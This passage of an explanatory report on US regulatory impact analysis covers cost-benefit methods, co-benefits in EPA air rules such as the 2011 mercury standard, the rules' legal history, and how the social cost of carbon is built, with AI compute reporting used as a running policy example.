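# Valuing tail-risk benefits and co-benefits in regulatory impact analysis of technology rules

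## What a regulatory impact analysis is and when one is required

A regulatory impact analysis is a government's written estimate of the benefits and costs of a proposed rule and its alternatives. US agencies have had to consider costs and benefits for their largest rules since the 1970s. The main requirement now comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office, reviews the analyses together with the rules. This kind of analysis works best for harms that happen often enough to count, such as road deaths. It is harder to apply to a rule that addresses a tail risk, meaning a small chance of a very large loss, because the benefit is a small reduction in an already low probability.

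The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) treats regulatory impact analysis as a broader term than cost-benefit analysis, though many people use the two interchangeably. Regulatory impact analysis also includes cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares ways of reaching a fixed goal, and distributional analysis, which shows who gains and who bears the costs. The results rarely determine the decision alone, because agencies also consider what the statute requires and what the current administration wants. The order requires only that benefits "justify" costs, so agencies can also consider benefits that nobody could quantify.

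### From the problem to the alternatives

A hypothetical rule might cover tanks that hold toxic chemicals. A burst tank can kill people nearby, and the owner bears only part of that loss. The rest is an externality, a harm or gain that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. An analysis starts by identifying a market failure of this kind, because without one it is hard to explain why owners would not make their tanks safe on their own.

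The analyst then sets the baseline, a forecast of the world without the rule, which can differ a good deal from the present. If insurers are already pushing owners to refit a third of the tanks, the analyst attributes neither the lives those refits save nor their cost to the rule. Early compliance complicates this because some owners will refit in anticipation of the rule. In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson (2025) argued for showing the effects of early compliance separately, along with any effects that Congress had already made unavoidable, because the analysis is meant to inform the agency's own decision.

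The next step is to identify the alternatives. The agency might require refits for all tanks, refits for only the largest ones, or just inspections. The analyst estimates the benefits and costs of each option against the same baseline. Robinson suggested counting the resources that go in as costs and the outcomes that come out as benefits, and putting any offsetting effect in the same column as the effect it offsets. If refitting injures some welders, those injuries reduce the benefits. Counting them as costs instead would change both totals but not the net figure.

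### The value of a statistical life

The tank rule costs money and saves lives, so the analyst needs a way to compare the two. US agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is what people together would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Across the whole group that is one expected death avoided, and together they would pay $10 million for it. The value is the individual payment divided by the individual cut in risk:

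$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

The $10 million figure in this example describes how people trade money against small risks of death. It is not the price of a known person's life, and few people would accept that sum in exchange for certain death. Economists estimate the figure mainly from the extra pay that workers earn in dangerous jobs and from surveys that ask people what they would pay for more safety.

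Agencies choose their own values of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023 and updates its figure yearly. The Environmental Protection Agency starts from $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is about $11.5 million in 2024 dollars after adjusting for inflation alone. A round $10 million is a little lower than both, but it makes the arithmetic in worked examples easier to follow.

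### Discounting and the summary table

Costs and benefits seldom arrive in the same year. Discounting converts future amounts into today's terms, on the principle that a dollar later is worth less than a dollar now. A benefit B that arrives in t years, at a yearly discount rate r, has a present value of

B ÷ (1 + r)^t

The discount rate makes a large difference over long periods. At 3 percent, $100 million in 30 years is worth about $41 million today; at 7 percent, it is worth about $13 million. Agencies currently report results at both rates. The 7 percent rate is based on returns on private investment, and the 3 percent rate is closer to what ordinary savers earn. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) traces the 7 percent figure to 1992, when the White House budget office lowered its default from 10 percent.

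Suppose refitting the largest tanks costs $50 million upfront and prevents an average of half a death a year for 20 years. At $10 million per expected death avoided, the benefit is $5 million a year. Refitting every tank costs $70 million and has a benefit of $6.5 million a year. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Option | Cost | Benefits at 3% | Net benefits at 3% | Benefits at 7% | Net benefits at 7% |
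|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the largest tanks | 50 | 74.4 | 24.4 | 53.0 | 3.0 |
| Refit all tanks | 70 | 96.7 | 26.7 | 68.9 | −1.1 |

The stricter option is better at a 3 percent discount rate, but its costs exceed its benefits at 7 percent. Rules against rare disasters often require spending at the start and provide protection over decades, so their estimated net benefits are unusually sensitive to the rate.

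The table also shows why ratios mislead. At 3 percent, the narrower option returns $1.49 per dollar and the stricter one $1.38, but the stricter one yields $2.3 million more in net benefits. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a set of frequently asked questions from the Office of Management and Budget, which houses OIRA, therefore favors net benefits over ratios. Under the same guidance, agencies list transfers (payments that move money between groups without using up resources) and describe in words the effects they could not quantify.

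Robinson pointed out that the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates, and some contain no quantified benefits at all. It is unclear how much of this comes from missing data or short deadlines, and how much from reluctance to undermine a policy the administration already prefers.

### Which rules need a full analysis

For most of the thousands of rules that agencies issue each year, Executive Order 12866 requires them only to consider some general principles. If a rule is "significant", the agency must also send it to OIRA with an assessment of its costs and benefits. A rule is significant if it has a large economic effect, conflicts with another agency's work, changes the budgetary impact of programs such as grants or loans, or raises novel legal or policy issues. Only rules that meet the economic test, in section 3(f)(1) of the order, require the full analysis, in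 which the agency quantifies effects as far as feasible and compares the alternatives. A rule that is significant only because it raises novel issues therefore doesn't require the full analysis.

The dollar threshold in the economic test is $100 million a year. President Biden raised it to $200 million in April 2023 through Executive Order 14094, to be adjusted every three years for economic growth. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which restored the $100 million threshold. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list dated May 21, 2026, uses the restored figure and again labels rules above it "economically significant". The restored threshold is not adjusted for inflation. Because consumer prices have more than doubled since 1993, it now covers rules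 that are much smaller in real terms than those it covered at first.

The $100 million threshold applies to a rule's effect on the economy, which includes benefits as well as costs. At $10 million per expected death avoided, a rule that prevents ten expected deaths a year reaches the threshold on its benefits alone. A rule with a smaller effect can also meet the test if it would materially harm a sector of the economy, competition, jobs or public safety. A safety rule may therefore need the full analysis even if the agency expects it to be inexpensive.

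Few rules meet the threshold. Crews (2026) counted 98 economically significant rules among the 449 that OIRA reviewed in 2025. The count appears in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, a yearly survey from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation. In 2024, when the threshold was twice as high, OIRA reviewed 172 rules above it. The number fell despite the lower threshold, most likely because the new administration was writing fewer large rules.

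Presidents long exempted independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission, from OIRA review on the ground that Congress had designed them to stand apart from the White House. A February 2025 order extended the review to these agencies, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy (Federal Register, 2025).

Congress has also required narrower analyses, which apply whether or not a rule meets the economic test in the executive order. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to collect information must estimate the burden on respondents and get the budget office's approval, so even a small reporting rule needs at least that much analysis. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires a study of effects on small businesses and other small entities when a rule would significantly affect a substantial number of them. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires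 an assessment when a mandate may cost state, local and tribal governments or the private sector more than $100 million in a year, a threshold that rises with inflation.

Repealing a rule has benefits and costs too, but the current White House has put less emphasis on analyzing them. In October 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting administrator, encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments rather than impact analyses, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*.

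### Circular A-4 and its versions

The executive order leaves most questions of method to Circular A-4, the White House guidance on how US agencies carry out regulatory impact analysis. The budget office issued it in 2003, under President George W. Bush, and did not revise it for twenty years. Robinson singled out a warning that appears in both the original and the revised text: "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula."

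The Biden administration completed a revision in November 2023. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the new text dropped the 7 percent discount rate and set a default of 2 percent, declining gradually to 1.1 percent for effects in the years 2164 to 2172. The lower rate gives distant harms much more weight. A loss of $100 million a century from now is worth about $115,000 today at 7 percent, and about $13.8 million at a constant 2 percent.

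Cordes, one of eight invited peer reviewers, agreed that a 7 percent discount rate was too high but doubted the draft's replacement, 1.7 percent. Cordes objected that this figure was falsely precise and drew on years when monetary policy had held Treasury rates down. Cordes thought a default of 3 percent, with a range from 2 percent to 4 or 5 percent, would be easier to defend. The budget office only rounded its figure up to 2 percent.

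The revision also invited agencies to give more weight to gains and losses that fall on poorer people. Cordes objected that weighting merges two separate questions into one number, so readers can't clearly tell whether a rule makes society richer overall or whether it shares the gains fairly. In the final text, agencies that used weights still had to present unweighted results as their primary estimates.

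The two texts also differed on how to treat effects outside the United States, which is important for disasters that cross borders. Under the 2003 text, agencies focus on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. The 2023 text gave agencies more freedom to count those effects in the main estimate.

The revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024 and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which contains that order, also directs agencies to cut ten existing rules for each new one. The budget office revoked the revision and reinstated the 2003 version by a memorandum of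 February 12, so the revision was in force for about six weeks for most final rules. In April the office's director also restored the 1992 text of the companion circular on federal spending programs, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025).

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is still in effect. Cordes described it as the guiding document in February 2026, and the White House list of budget office memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, includes no later memorandum on the circular.

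### Impact assessments in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission writes its impact assessments before it proposes legislation, whereas a US agency usually writes one for a rule under a law that Congress has already passed. Commission staff compare the economic, social and environmental effects of several options, and they may rank the options on several criteria without calculating a single net figure. An internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the drafts. British departments assess both bills and secondary legislation, paying particular attention to the direct cost to business, and an independent Regulatory Policy Committee examines the more important assessments. The UK discount rate of 3.5 percent also has a different basis from the American rates. Cordes explains that it adds 1.5 percent for people's preference for having things sooner to 2 percent for expected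 growth, on the reasoning that an extra pound will matter less to a richer future population.

### Compute reporting as the running case

Compute reporting is a duty to tell the government about AI training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model) or computing clusters above a set size. The Commerce Department proposed this duty in 2024 to carry out an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its paperwork costs are fairly easy to estimate, but its main benefit, a lower chance of an unprecedented disaster, is harder to estimate and would depend entirely on how officials and developers used the reports.

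## Separating the target benefit from co-benefits, and deciding whether both count

A rule that requires chemical tanks to be refitted so that they won't burst will often stop slow leaks into the groundwater as well. The drop in deaths from bursts is the rule's target benefit, the reduction in harm that is its stated purpose. Cleaner groundwater is a co-benefit, a gain the rule causes that is not its stated purpose. A few welders will get hurt during the refits, and those injuries are a countervailing risk, a harm the rule causes.

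Leaks are common and bursts are rare, so an analyst will probably have better data on the co-benefit than on the target benefit. The same is likely for many rules against rare disasters, including compute reporting, whose co-benefits may be easier to value than a lower chance of catastrophe. When co-benefits make up most of the measurable value, whether analysts count them can decide whether a rule appears to be worth its cost. In the United States, the debate over counting co-benefits has mostly been about air pollution, and the best-known case is a 2011 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on mercury from power plants.

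### How to sort the effects

The sorting takes four steps:

1. Name the harm that the agency wants to reduce. The statute behind the rule usually identifies it.
2. List every other change that compliance would cause, measured against the baseline.
3. Mark each change as a co-benefit if people gain from it, or as a countervailing risk if they lose.
4. Remove anything that another rule already secures, and anything that is already on the list under a different name.

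Separating the target benefit from co-benefits can take some judgment. In 1998 EPA limited nitrogen oxides to reduce the ozone that drifts across state lines, but nitrogen oxides also form fine particles and pollute water. In *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2020) treated ozone as the target because the rule's purpose was clear, and classed the particle and water gains as co-benefits. If they had named nitrogen oxides as the target, the ozone gain would have become a co-benefit, because they class gains from reducing pollutants that form from the target as co-benefits.

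A benefit's label as target or co-benefit can also change over time. Congress wrote the 1975 fuel economy law to save oil and added reducing greenhouse gases as a second goal in 2007, which turned a co-benefit into a target benefit. The 1990 acid rain program was mainly meant to protect forests and lakes, but most of its monetized benefits have come from fewer deaths due to fine particles, a danger researchers understood properly only after the program began.

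The 2003 version of Circular A-4, now back in force, tells agencies to identify "undesirable side-effects and ancillary benefits" and to add them to the direct benefits and costs "as appropriate". The instruction to look for co-benefits is plain, but "as appropriate" leaves some room to argue about adding them in. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), the April 2023 draft, replaced the checklist containing this line with five broader steps, one of which was to estimate benefits, costs and transfers. The change fits the view of many economists that ancillary benefits don't need a category of their own.

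### Gains that another rule already secures

An analyst can count the same gain twice within a single rule. If houses near the refitted tanks rise in price because buyers feel safer, the increase partly reflects the drop in risk that the analyst has already valued as deaths avoided, so adding both would overstate the benefit.

Double counting across two rules is harder to detect. EPA's guidelines address it by requiring the baseline to assume full compliance with every rule already adopted, including rules not yet in effect. Some critics think this is not enough. In a 2015 passage that Aldy and colleagues quote, Gray argued that EPA is "double-counting reductions already mandated" whenever it counts reductions in fine particles or ozone in its analyses of other rules.

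Whether that is right depends on how companies respond to the second rule. Suppose an existing rule makes power plants remove 100 tons of fine particles a year, which they do with filters. A new rule makes them remove 100 tons of a toxic gas, and the equipment for this also catches 0.3 tons of particles for each ton of gas. If the filters catch x tons, the plants remove this many tons of particles in total:

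x + (0.3 × 100)

If the plants keep running their filters as before, the filters remove 100 tons and the total is 130, so the new rule has a co-benefit of 30 tons. But the plants could turn the filters down until they remove only 70 tons, which Aldy and colleagues describe as regulatory rebound. The total would then return to the required 100 tons and the co-benefit would be zero, though the money saved on filters would reduce the cost of the new rule. The 30 tons should be counted in the first case, but counting them in the second would be double counting.

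So an older rule doesn't by itself determine whether co-benefits count. The analyst has to predict how companies will adjust their other controls. In Aldy and colleagues' model, plants have more reason to keep the filters running if the filters also catch some of the toxic gas.

### The 2011 mercury rule

The figures in EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2011) are annual amounts for 2016, in 2007 dollars. The effects are grouped below, using a 3 percent discount rate.

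| Effect | Category | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Less harm to children's IQ from mercury | Target benefit | 0.004 to 0.006 |
| Less exposure to other toxic pollutants, such as arsenic | Target benefit | Not valued |
| Fewer deaths and illnesses from fine particles | Co-benefit | About 36 to 89 |
| Lower carbon dioxide emissions | Co-benefit | 0.36 |
| Compliance | Cost | 9.6 |

Total benefits are $37 billion to $90 billion, and net benefits are $27 billion to $80 billion. Without the co-benefits, the rule would show a net loss of nearly its full $9.6 billion cost, which is at least 1,600 times the monetized benefit from reducing mercury.

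The mercury figure of $4 million to $6 million is so small partly because EPA valued only the IQ loss in children exposed through freshwater fish that their households catch for recreation. It expected the rule to save about 511 IQ points a year and valued each by its effect on future earnings, which works out to roughly $8,000 to $12,000 a point. The model also left out 40 to 45 percent of the exposed population because they lived too far from any water with fish samples. Including them would not quite double the figure. Any much larger target benefit would have to come from effects that EPA did not value, such as other harm from mercury and the effects of the other toxic pollutants.

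The particle benefits are large because the scrubbers plants use to remove acid gases also remove sulfur dioxide, which turns into fine particles in the air. EPA projected that the rule would cut the power sector's sulfur dioxide emissions in 2015 from 3.4 million to 2.1 million tons. The rule also let coal plants meet a sulfur dioxide limit instead of the hydrogen chloride limit, so the rule itself did not clearly separate the target from the side effect.

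EPA expected the lower particle levels to prevent 4,200 to 11,000 early deaths a year, depending on which of two long-term health studies it used. Preventing these deaths accounts for over 90 percent of the total benefits. EPA's values come to about $8 million per death prevented, after discounting for the delay between cleaner air and longer lives. At a round $10 million with no discounting, preventing the same deaths would be worth $42 billion to $110 billion a year.

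The last step is to check whether another rule has already secured some of the gains. In July 2011, EPA had finalized the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, which also cut sulfur dioxide from power plants. EPA included that rule in the baseline and credited the mercury rule only with the additional cuts. It also published a combined estimate for the two rules, because most of the benefits of each came from the same kind of reduction. EPA did not remodel the mercury reductions for the final rule, and noted that mercury benefits were too small to affect the rounded total.

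Some public statements about the rule did not separate target benefits from co-benefits. In a fact sheet, EPA (2015) listed up to 11,000 premature deaths avoided in a chart of the health benefits of standards "to reduce mercury and other air toxics". The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, gives the same number on its page *Final Determination from EPA*, right after listing the harms of mercury, toxic metals and acid gases. A reader could easily conclude that mercury was killing thousands of people a year. Labeling the co-benefits clearly would have avoided this without changing the net benefits.

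### How often co-benefits decide the result

The mercury rule is an extreme case, but many other air rules have also depended on co-benefits. Aldy and colleagues collected all 58 major Clean Air Act rules that EPA issued from 1997 to 2019. They dropped ten for which EPA had not estimated any benefits in dollars, typically because it had only calculated the cost per ton of pollution removed. For the remaining 48, they read the statute, the rule and the impact analysis to identify the target pollutant. They counted all the benefits of reducing that pollutant, to crops as well as health, as target benefits. When the target was sulfur dioxide, they counted the resulting drop in fine particles as a co-benefit.

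They then compared benefits and costs for a single year in which each rule was fully in force. Where EPA gave a range, they averaged the two ends. Co-benefits made up about 46 percent of monetized benefits on average, and reductions in fine particles accounted for 96 percent of all monetized co-benefits. Exactly half of the rules would have shown a net loss if only their target benefits had been counted. The abstract of the published version, *Cobenefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2021), gives this share as "nearly half".

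The average covers very different kinds of rules. All 16 rules that targeted fine particles passed a benefit-cost test on their target benefits alone. Among the rules on hazardous pollutants such as mercury, 79 percent had monetized target benefits below their costs.

These shares depend partly on how benefits are classified. Three joint vehicle rules targeted both carbon dioxide and fuel economy, and Aldy and colleagues counted the fuel savings as a target benefit. Counting them as a co-benefit would have moved about $130 billion from target benefits to co-benefits.

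The 46 percent may also partly reflect which benefits are easiest to measure. Aldy and colleagues pointed out that once an agency has shown that benefits exceed costs, it has little reason to value more of them. Methods for valuing reductions in fine particles are well established, so analysts may value those and leave out the target benefit. A low number for a target benefit is therefore weak evidence that the benefit is small. The evidence is even weaker for disasters that have never happened, because there are fewer data on them than on mercury.

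### Arguments over counting co-benefits

Most economists who study regulation would count everything. If T is the target benefit, K the co-benefits, R the countervailing risks and C the cost, then

net benefit = T + K − R − C

and moving an item from T to K leaves the result unchanged. Aldy and colleagues therefore call co-benefits "simply a semantic category of benefits". A person who avoids a fatal heart attack gains just as much whether Congress was thinking about mercury or about particles. Leaving out K also makes the comparison lopsided, because C still includes the full price of equipment that removes both.

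Critics of counting co-benefits object that an agency has only the powers Congress gave it. Under the Clean Air Act, fine particles have their own program, in which EPA sets a national air quality standard and the states plan how to meet it. If EPA can justify an expensive toxics rule mainly by its effect on particles, it may be able to get around the limits of the particle program. Chief Justice Roberts raised this worry in 2015, when the Supreme Court heard the challenge to the mercury rule.

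This is a serious legal objection, but it has less force against an impact analysis, which does not give an agency new authority. Analysts can report all the effects and leave courts to decide which ones the statute allows the agency to rely on. Counting only the effects that fall within the statute's purpose would also exclude countervailing risks, which few critics want agencies to ignore. EPA was inconsistent about this in 2020. It set aside particle benefits when it reconsidered the mercury rule, yet it counted changes in traffic deaths and congestion in its analysis of new fuel economy standards.

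Another objection is that a direct rule would be cheaper. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, wrote in 2012 that if the particle benefits were legitimate, confronting particles directly would achieve them more cost-effectively. Smith had made a similar argument in 2011. Aldy and colleagues reply that a direct rule gives up part of the original target benefit, so the cost saving alone doesn't show that it is better. The direct rule has higher net benefits only if

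cost saved > target benefit lost

when both rules deliver the same co-benefit. Suppose a toxics rule costs $100 million and brings $30 million in toxics benefits and $120 million in particle benefits, for a net gain of $50 million. A direct particle rule achieves the same $120 million but only $10 million of the toxics benefit. If it costs $60 million, its net gain is $70 million and the critics are right. If it costs $90 million, its net gain is only $40 million and the toxics rule is better.

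On the monetized figures alone, this test gives critics of the mercury rule a good case. The rule's monetized mercury benefit was at most $6 million, so a direct particle rule with the same effect on particles would have had higher net benefits if it saved even 0.1 percent of the $9.6 billion cost. The argument for the mercury rule over a direct rule depends mostly on the toxic effects that EPA could not value.

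The direct rule also has to be a real option. In April 2020 EPA proposed to keep the national particle standard unchanged, and in May it published a mercury decision that gave no weight to particle benefits. Anyone who rejected the mercury rule hoping for a cheaper particle rule would have ended up with neither. Analysts should therefore include direct regulation among the alternatives where the law allows it, but not assume that it will happen.

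Critics also worry that so many rules depend on one uncertain relationship, the link between low levels of fine particles and early death. If estimates of that link are too high, so are the estimated benefits of dozens of rules, and the errors don't cancel out. EPA assumed in 2011 that all fine particles are equally deadly whatever their chemistry, and that each reduction in particles brings a proportional reduction in deaths even where the air is already fairly clean.

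The 2011 analysis contains enough detail to test how much depends on the second assumption. EPA's higher estimate came from a study of places with at least 10 micrograms of particles per cubic meter of air, but only 11 percent of the deaths that the rule would avoid were in places with that much pollution. Counting only those deaths cuts the value of avoided adult deaths from $87 billion to about $9.6 billion, which is also the cost of the rule. The study behind the lower estimate included places with as little as 7.5 micrograms. The 73 percent of avoided deaths at or above that level account for about $25 billion of the lower estimate's $34 billion. So the rule still roughly breaks even or does better without counting deaths avoided in air cleaner than the studies covered, but the headline figure of $90 billion is much less secure.

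Repeated use of one estimate is thus a good reason to show how results change when it changes. It doesn't justify replacing that estimate with zero, which is also an estimate and probably a worse one given the evidence on particles.

### Michigan v. EPA and the mercury finding

The Clean Air Act allows EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants only if it finds this "appropriate and necessary". EPA had made that finding without considering cost, which it thought it could leave until it set the emission limits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was unreasonable and that the agency had to consider cost before deciding whether to regulate.

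The Court did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis and let EPA choose a reasonable way to account for cost. It also declined to decide whether co-benefits could count toward the finding. EPA had conceded that it did not rely on its impact analysis when it decided to regulate, so the Court did not need to rule on the estimated $37 billion to $90 billion in benefits. Both sides could therefore still claim that the law supported them.

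EPA considered the cost in 2016 and again found regulation appropriate and necessary. Four years later, under President Trump, it reversed the finding. The supporting memorandum, EPA's *Compliance Cost, HAP Benefits, and Ancillary Co-Pollutant Benefits* (2020), drew on the 2011 figures and listed the benefits of reducing hazardous air pollutants (HAP) separately. EPA now held that only benefits from the target pollutants should count in this legal decision. According to Aldy and colleagues, the reversal depended entirely on leaving out the particle benefits. The emission limits stayed in force.

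For a 2019 rule on carbon dioxide from power plants, the agency also published a second table that left out the co-benefits, alongside the usual summary of benefits and costs. In 2020 it proposed requiring that target benefits be stated separately for all future Clean Air Act rules. A separate table is harmless and may help readers, provided that the full total stays next to it. The mercury reversal went further because excluding the co-benefits determined the outcome.

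EPA restored the mercury finding in 2023, under President Biden. It relied mainly on the harm from the toxic pollutants, including effects it had not valued in dollars, and treated the particle benefits as further support. This made the finding less likely to fall if a court rejected co-benefits, but it left open the 2015 question of whether co-benefits count.

### EPA's 2026 decision on fine particles and ozone

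On January 12, 2026, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) traces the change to the impact analysis for a rule on stationary combustion turbines. The 2020 reversal had excluded particle benefits only where particles were not the target. The new practice also covers rules that target particles or ozone, so the target benefits of those rules no longer get a money value.

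EPA argued that its earlier analyses gave the public "a false sense of precision" by reporting single estimates. It said the problem was greater now that emissions have fallen and the remaining effects are harder to measure. It was particularly doubtful about benefits in places that already meet the national standards. It also noted that reductions in particles and ozone had accounted for most of the monetized benefits of many rules aimed at something else. EPA will continue to estimate changes in emissions, and it may resume putting money values on the benefits once it has enough confidence in the modeling.

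The most detailed answer is *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, published by Resources for the Future, which also issued the working paper by Aldy and colleagues. It points out that EPA published more than single estimates. The agency had given confidence intervals for decades and often reported results from two health studies side by side. In the 2000s it also worked with the White House budget office to survey experts on the uncertainty in the link between particles and deaths, and it used their answers in dozens of analyses. The 2011 mercury analysis supports this, with a range of $37 billion to $90 billion and several pages of caveats. EPA's complaint is fairer as a criticism of its press releases, which tended to quote the top of the range.

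Costs are uncertain as well. Resources for the Future found only six lines on cost uncertainty in the turbine analysis, ending with a remark that the costs might be too high, yet EPA reported them in dollars. This seems the strongest of the replies, because it is hard to see why uncertainty should rule out dollar values for benefits but not for costs. Circular A-4 instead recommends that agencies report the full range of possible results for both benefits and costs, together with a central estimate.

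Resources for the Future replied that national standards are policy choices about acceptable risk, and that the air in places that already meet them can still be harmful. Expert panels have repeatedly supported the assumption that deaths fall in proportion to particle levels with no safe threshold, and some recent studies suggest that the effect per microgram is even larger in cleaner air. EPA has acknowledged that the relationship is less certain below 8 micrograms, so its doubts have some basis. But it could have shown the benefits above and below the standard separately, as it has done before.

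EPA also cited a lack of confidence in money values such as the value of a statistical life, but a recent international review covered 277 studies from 49 countries, and US agencies have used the method under presidents of both parties. The figure of about $10 million per death avoided is debatable. Without any figure, though, readers have to compare a cost in dollars with emissions in tons, and many will probably treat the missing benefit as zero. In *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026), Harvard pulmonologist Mary Rice expressed concern about the effects on health.

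The main court rulings since then have concerned the national particle standard, which directly limits the pollutant whose reduction is the usual co-benefit. In 2024 EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter, which it estimated would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths and bring as much as $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. Under President Trump the agency asked a federal appeals court to strike down the new limit, partly because the previous leadership had not considered costs to businesses. A three-judge panel unanimously refused in June 2026 (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*).

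The following month another ruling gave EPA until early 2027 to identify the areas that violate the limit (Silva, 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*). Industry groups then asked the Supreme Court to review the June decision, arguing that EPA's scientific review was not thorough enough (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). These cases concern whether the limit is lawful, and they do not settle whether EPA may decline to put a money value on the health benefits of its rules.

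## How a social cost per tonne is built, and why AI risk has no equivalent

EPA's analysis of the 2011 mercury rule valued lower carbon dioxide emissions at $360 million a year. The agency multiplied the tonnes avoided by a standard price, the social cost of carbon, which is the dollar value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. This meant it did not have to model the climate again. A similar price for AI risk, per training run or per unit of computing, would make the benefits of many AI rules much easier to estimate. But a price per tonne works because of properties of carbon dioxide, few of which AI development shares.

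### From emissions to dollars

The latest full set of US federal values comes from EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which supported a rule on methane from oil and gas production. The calculation has four steps.

The analysts first project population, income and emissions through 2300, because greenhouse gases have effects long after they are emitted. EPA used a large set of possible futures, weighted by probability, instead of a single forecast.

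A climate model then projects temperatures from the emissions. Analysts run the whole calculation twice, once with the projected emissions and once with an added pulse of carbon dioxide in a chosen year, so that any difference between the two runs comes from the pulse.

The third step turns the extra warming into damage. Analysts estimate how many more people die in the heat, how much harvests change and how much property the sea floods, and value those losses at what people would pay to avoid them. EPA used three damage models side by side. Two add up separate kinds of damage, and the third is a statistical summary of earlier studies.

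Finally, the analysts discount the extra damage in each future year back to the year of the emissions, and divide by the size of the pulse. For a pulse of N tonnes in year t, extra damage D(s) in each later year s, and a constant discount rate r:

social cost per tonne = (1/N) × the sum over all years s of D(s) ÷ (1 + r)^(s − t)

EPA's rate actually varies from year to year. Like the UK rate, it combines time preference with expected growth, using a formula that Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

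r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, η is 1.5 and growth is 2 percent, the discount rate is 4 percent. If growth is zero, the rate falls to 1 percent and damage far in the future counts for much more. EPA chose its values of ρ and η so that the rate starts at about 1.5, 2 or 2.5 percent.

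Many of the inputs are uncertain, so EPA ran the calculation 10,000 times for each combination of damage model and discount rate, drawing the uncertain inputs at random. It averaged the results with an adjustment for risk, then averaged across the three damage models.

### Using the price

The resulting values, in 2020 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, depend on the starting discount rate and on when the emissions occur.

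| Year of emissions | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 120 | 190 | 340 |
| 2030 | 140 | 230 | 380 |
| 2050 | 200 | 310 | 480 |
| 2080 | 280 | 410 | 600 |

At the central value of $190 per tonne, which uses a 2 percent discount rate, a cut of 1 million tonnes in 2020 is worth $190 million. The same cut is worth $120 million at 2.5 percent and $340 million at 1.5 percent, so a rule that cost $150 million would fail a cost-benefit test only at the 2.5 percent rate.

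Cuts in later years need one more calculation. A cut of 1 million tonnes in 2030 is worth $230 million in 2030, and an analyst working in 2024 would discount that by six years:

$230 million ÷ 1.02^6 = about $204 million

EPA's exact method uses a slightly different discount factor, but this shortcut is off by less than 1 percent for the first ten years of emissions. The price per tonne rises over time because later emissions come when the world is already under more strain from warming, and because people would pay more to avoid the damage as they get richer.

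### How much of the price is a policy choice

Before the 2023 report, agencies used an interim value of $51 a tonne for 2020 emissions, at a constant discount rate of 3 percent. Lowering that rate to 2 percent, with no change to the science, raises the value to $121 and accounts for about half of the increase to $190. EPA's newer models and new discounting method account for the rest.

The choice of whose damage to count matters even more. For a tonne emitted in 2030, the central global value is $230, but EPA's two itemized damage models estimate only $14 and $16 of damage inside the United States. A separate EPA model that covers more kinds of damage, including wildfire smoke, estimates $37. Counting only damage within US borders would cut the estimated benefit of a climate rule by 84 to 94 percent.

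EPA considered these domestic figures too low even as a measure of harm to Americans, who also lose when climate damage abroad disrupts trade, investments and military bases. It also argued that other countries are more likely to cut their emissions if the United States counts global damage. The United States emits about 12 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, so if every government counted only the harm its emissions do at home, no government would count most of the climate damage to Americans. This is a good argument for using the global figure, but it rests partly on a prediction about diplomacy. A government that expects other countries to do little in return could reasonably give it less weight.

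The choice of damage model seems to matter much less. For 2030 emissions at a 2 percent rate, the three models give $219, $233 and $238. The totals agree partly by coincidence. Agriculture accounts for $103 of one model's total and only $4 of another's. The second model's total is still similar because it includes more deaths, as well as lost labor productivity, which the first omits. The science of climate damage is probably less settled than the similar totals suggest.

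### How the models treat catastrophe

The price is an average over the 10,000 runs, so it reflects the ones that turn out very badly. But it effectively values any damage the models leave out at zero. EPA's models omit most damage from extreme weather and much of the damage from tipping points, where a little more warming sets off a large and often irreversible change, such as the dieback of the Amazon rainforest.

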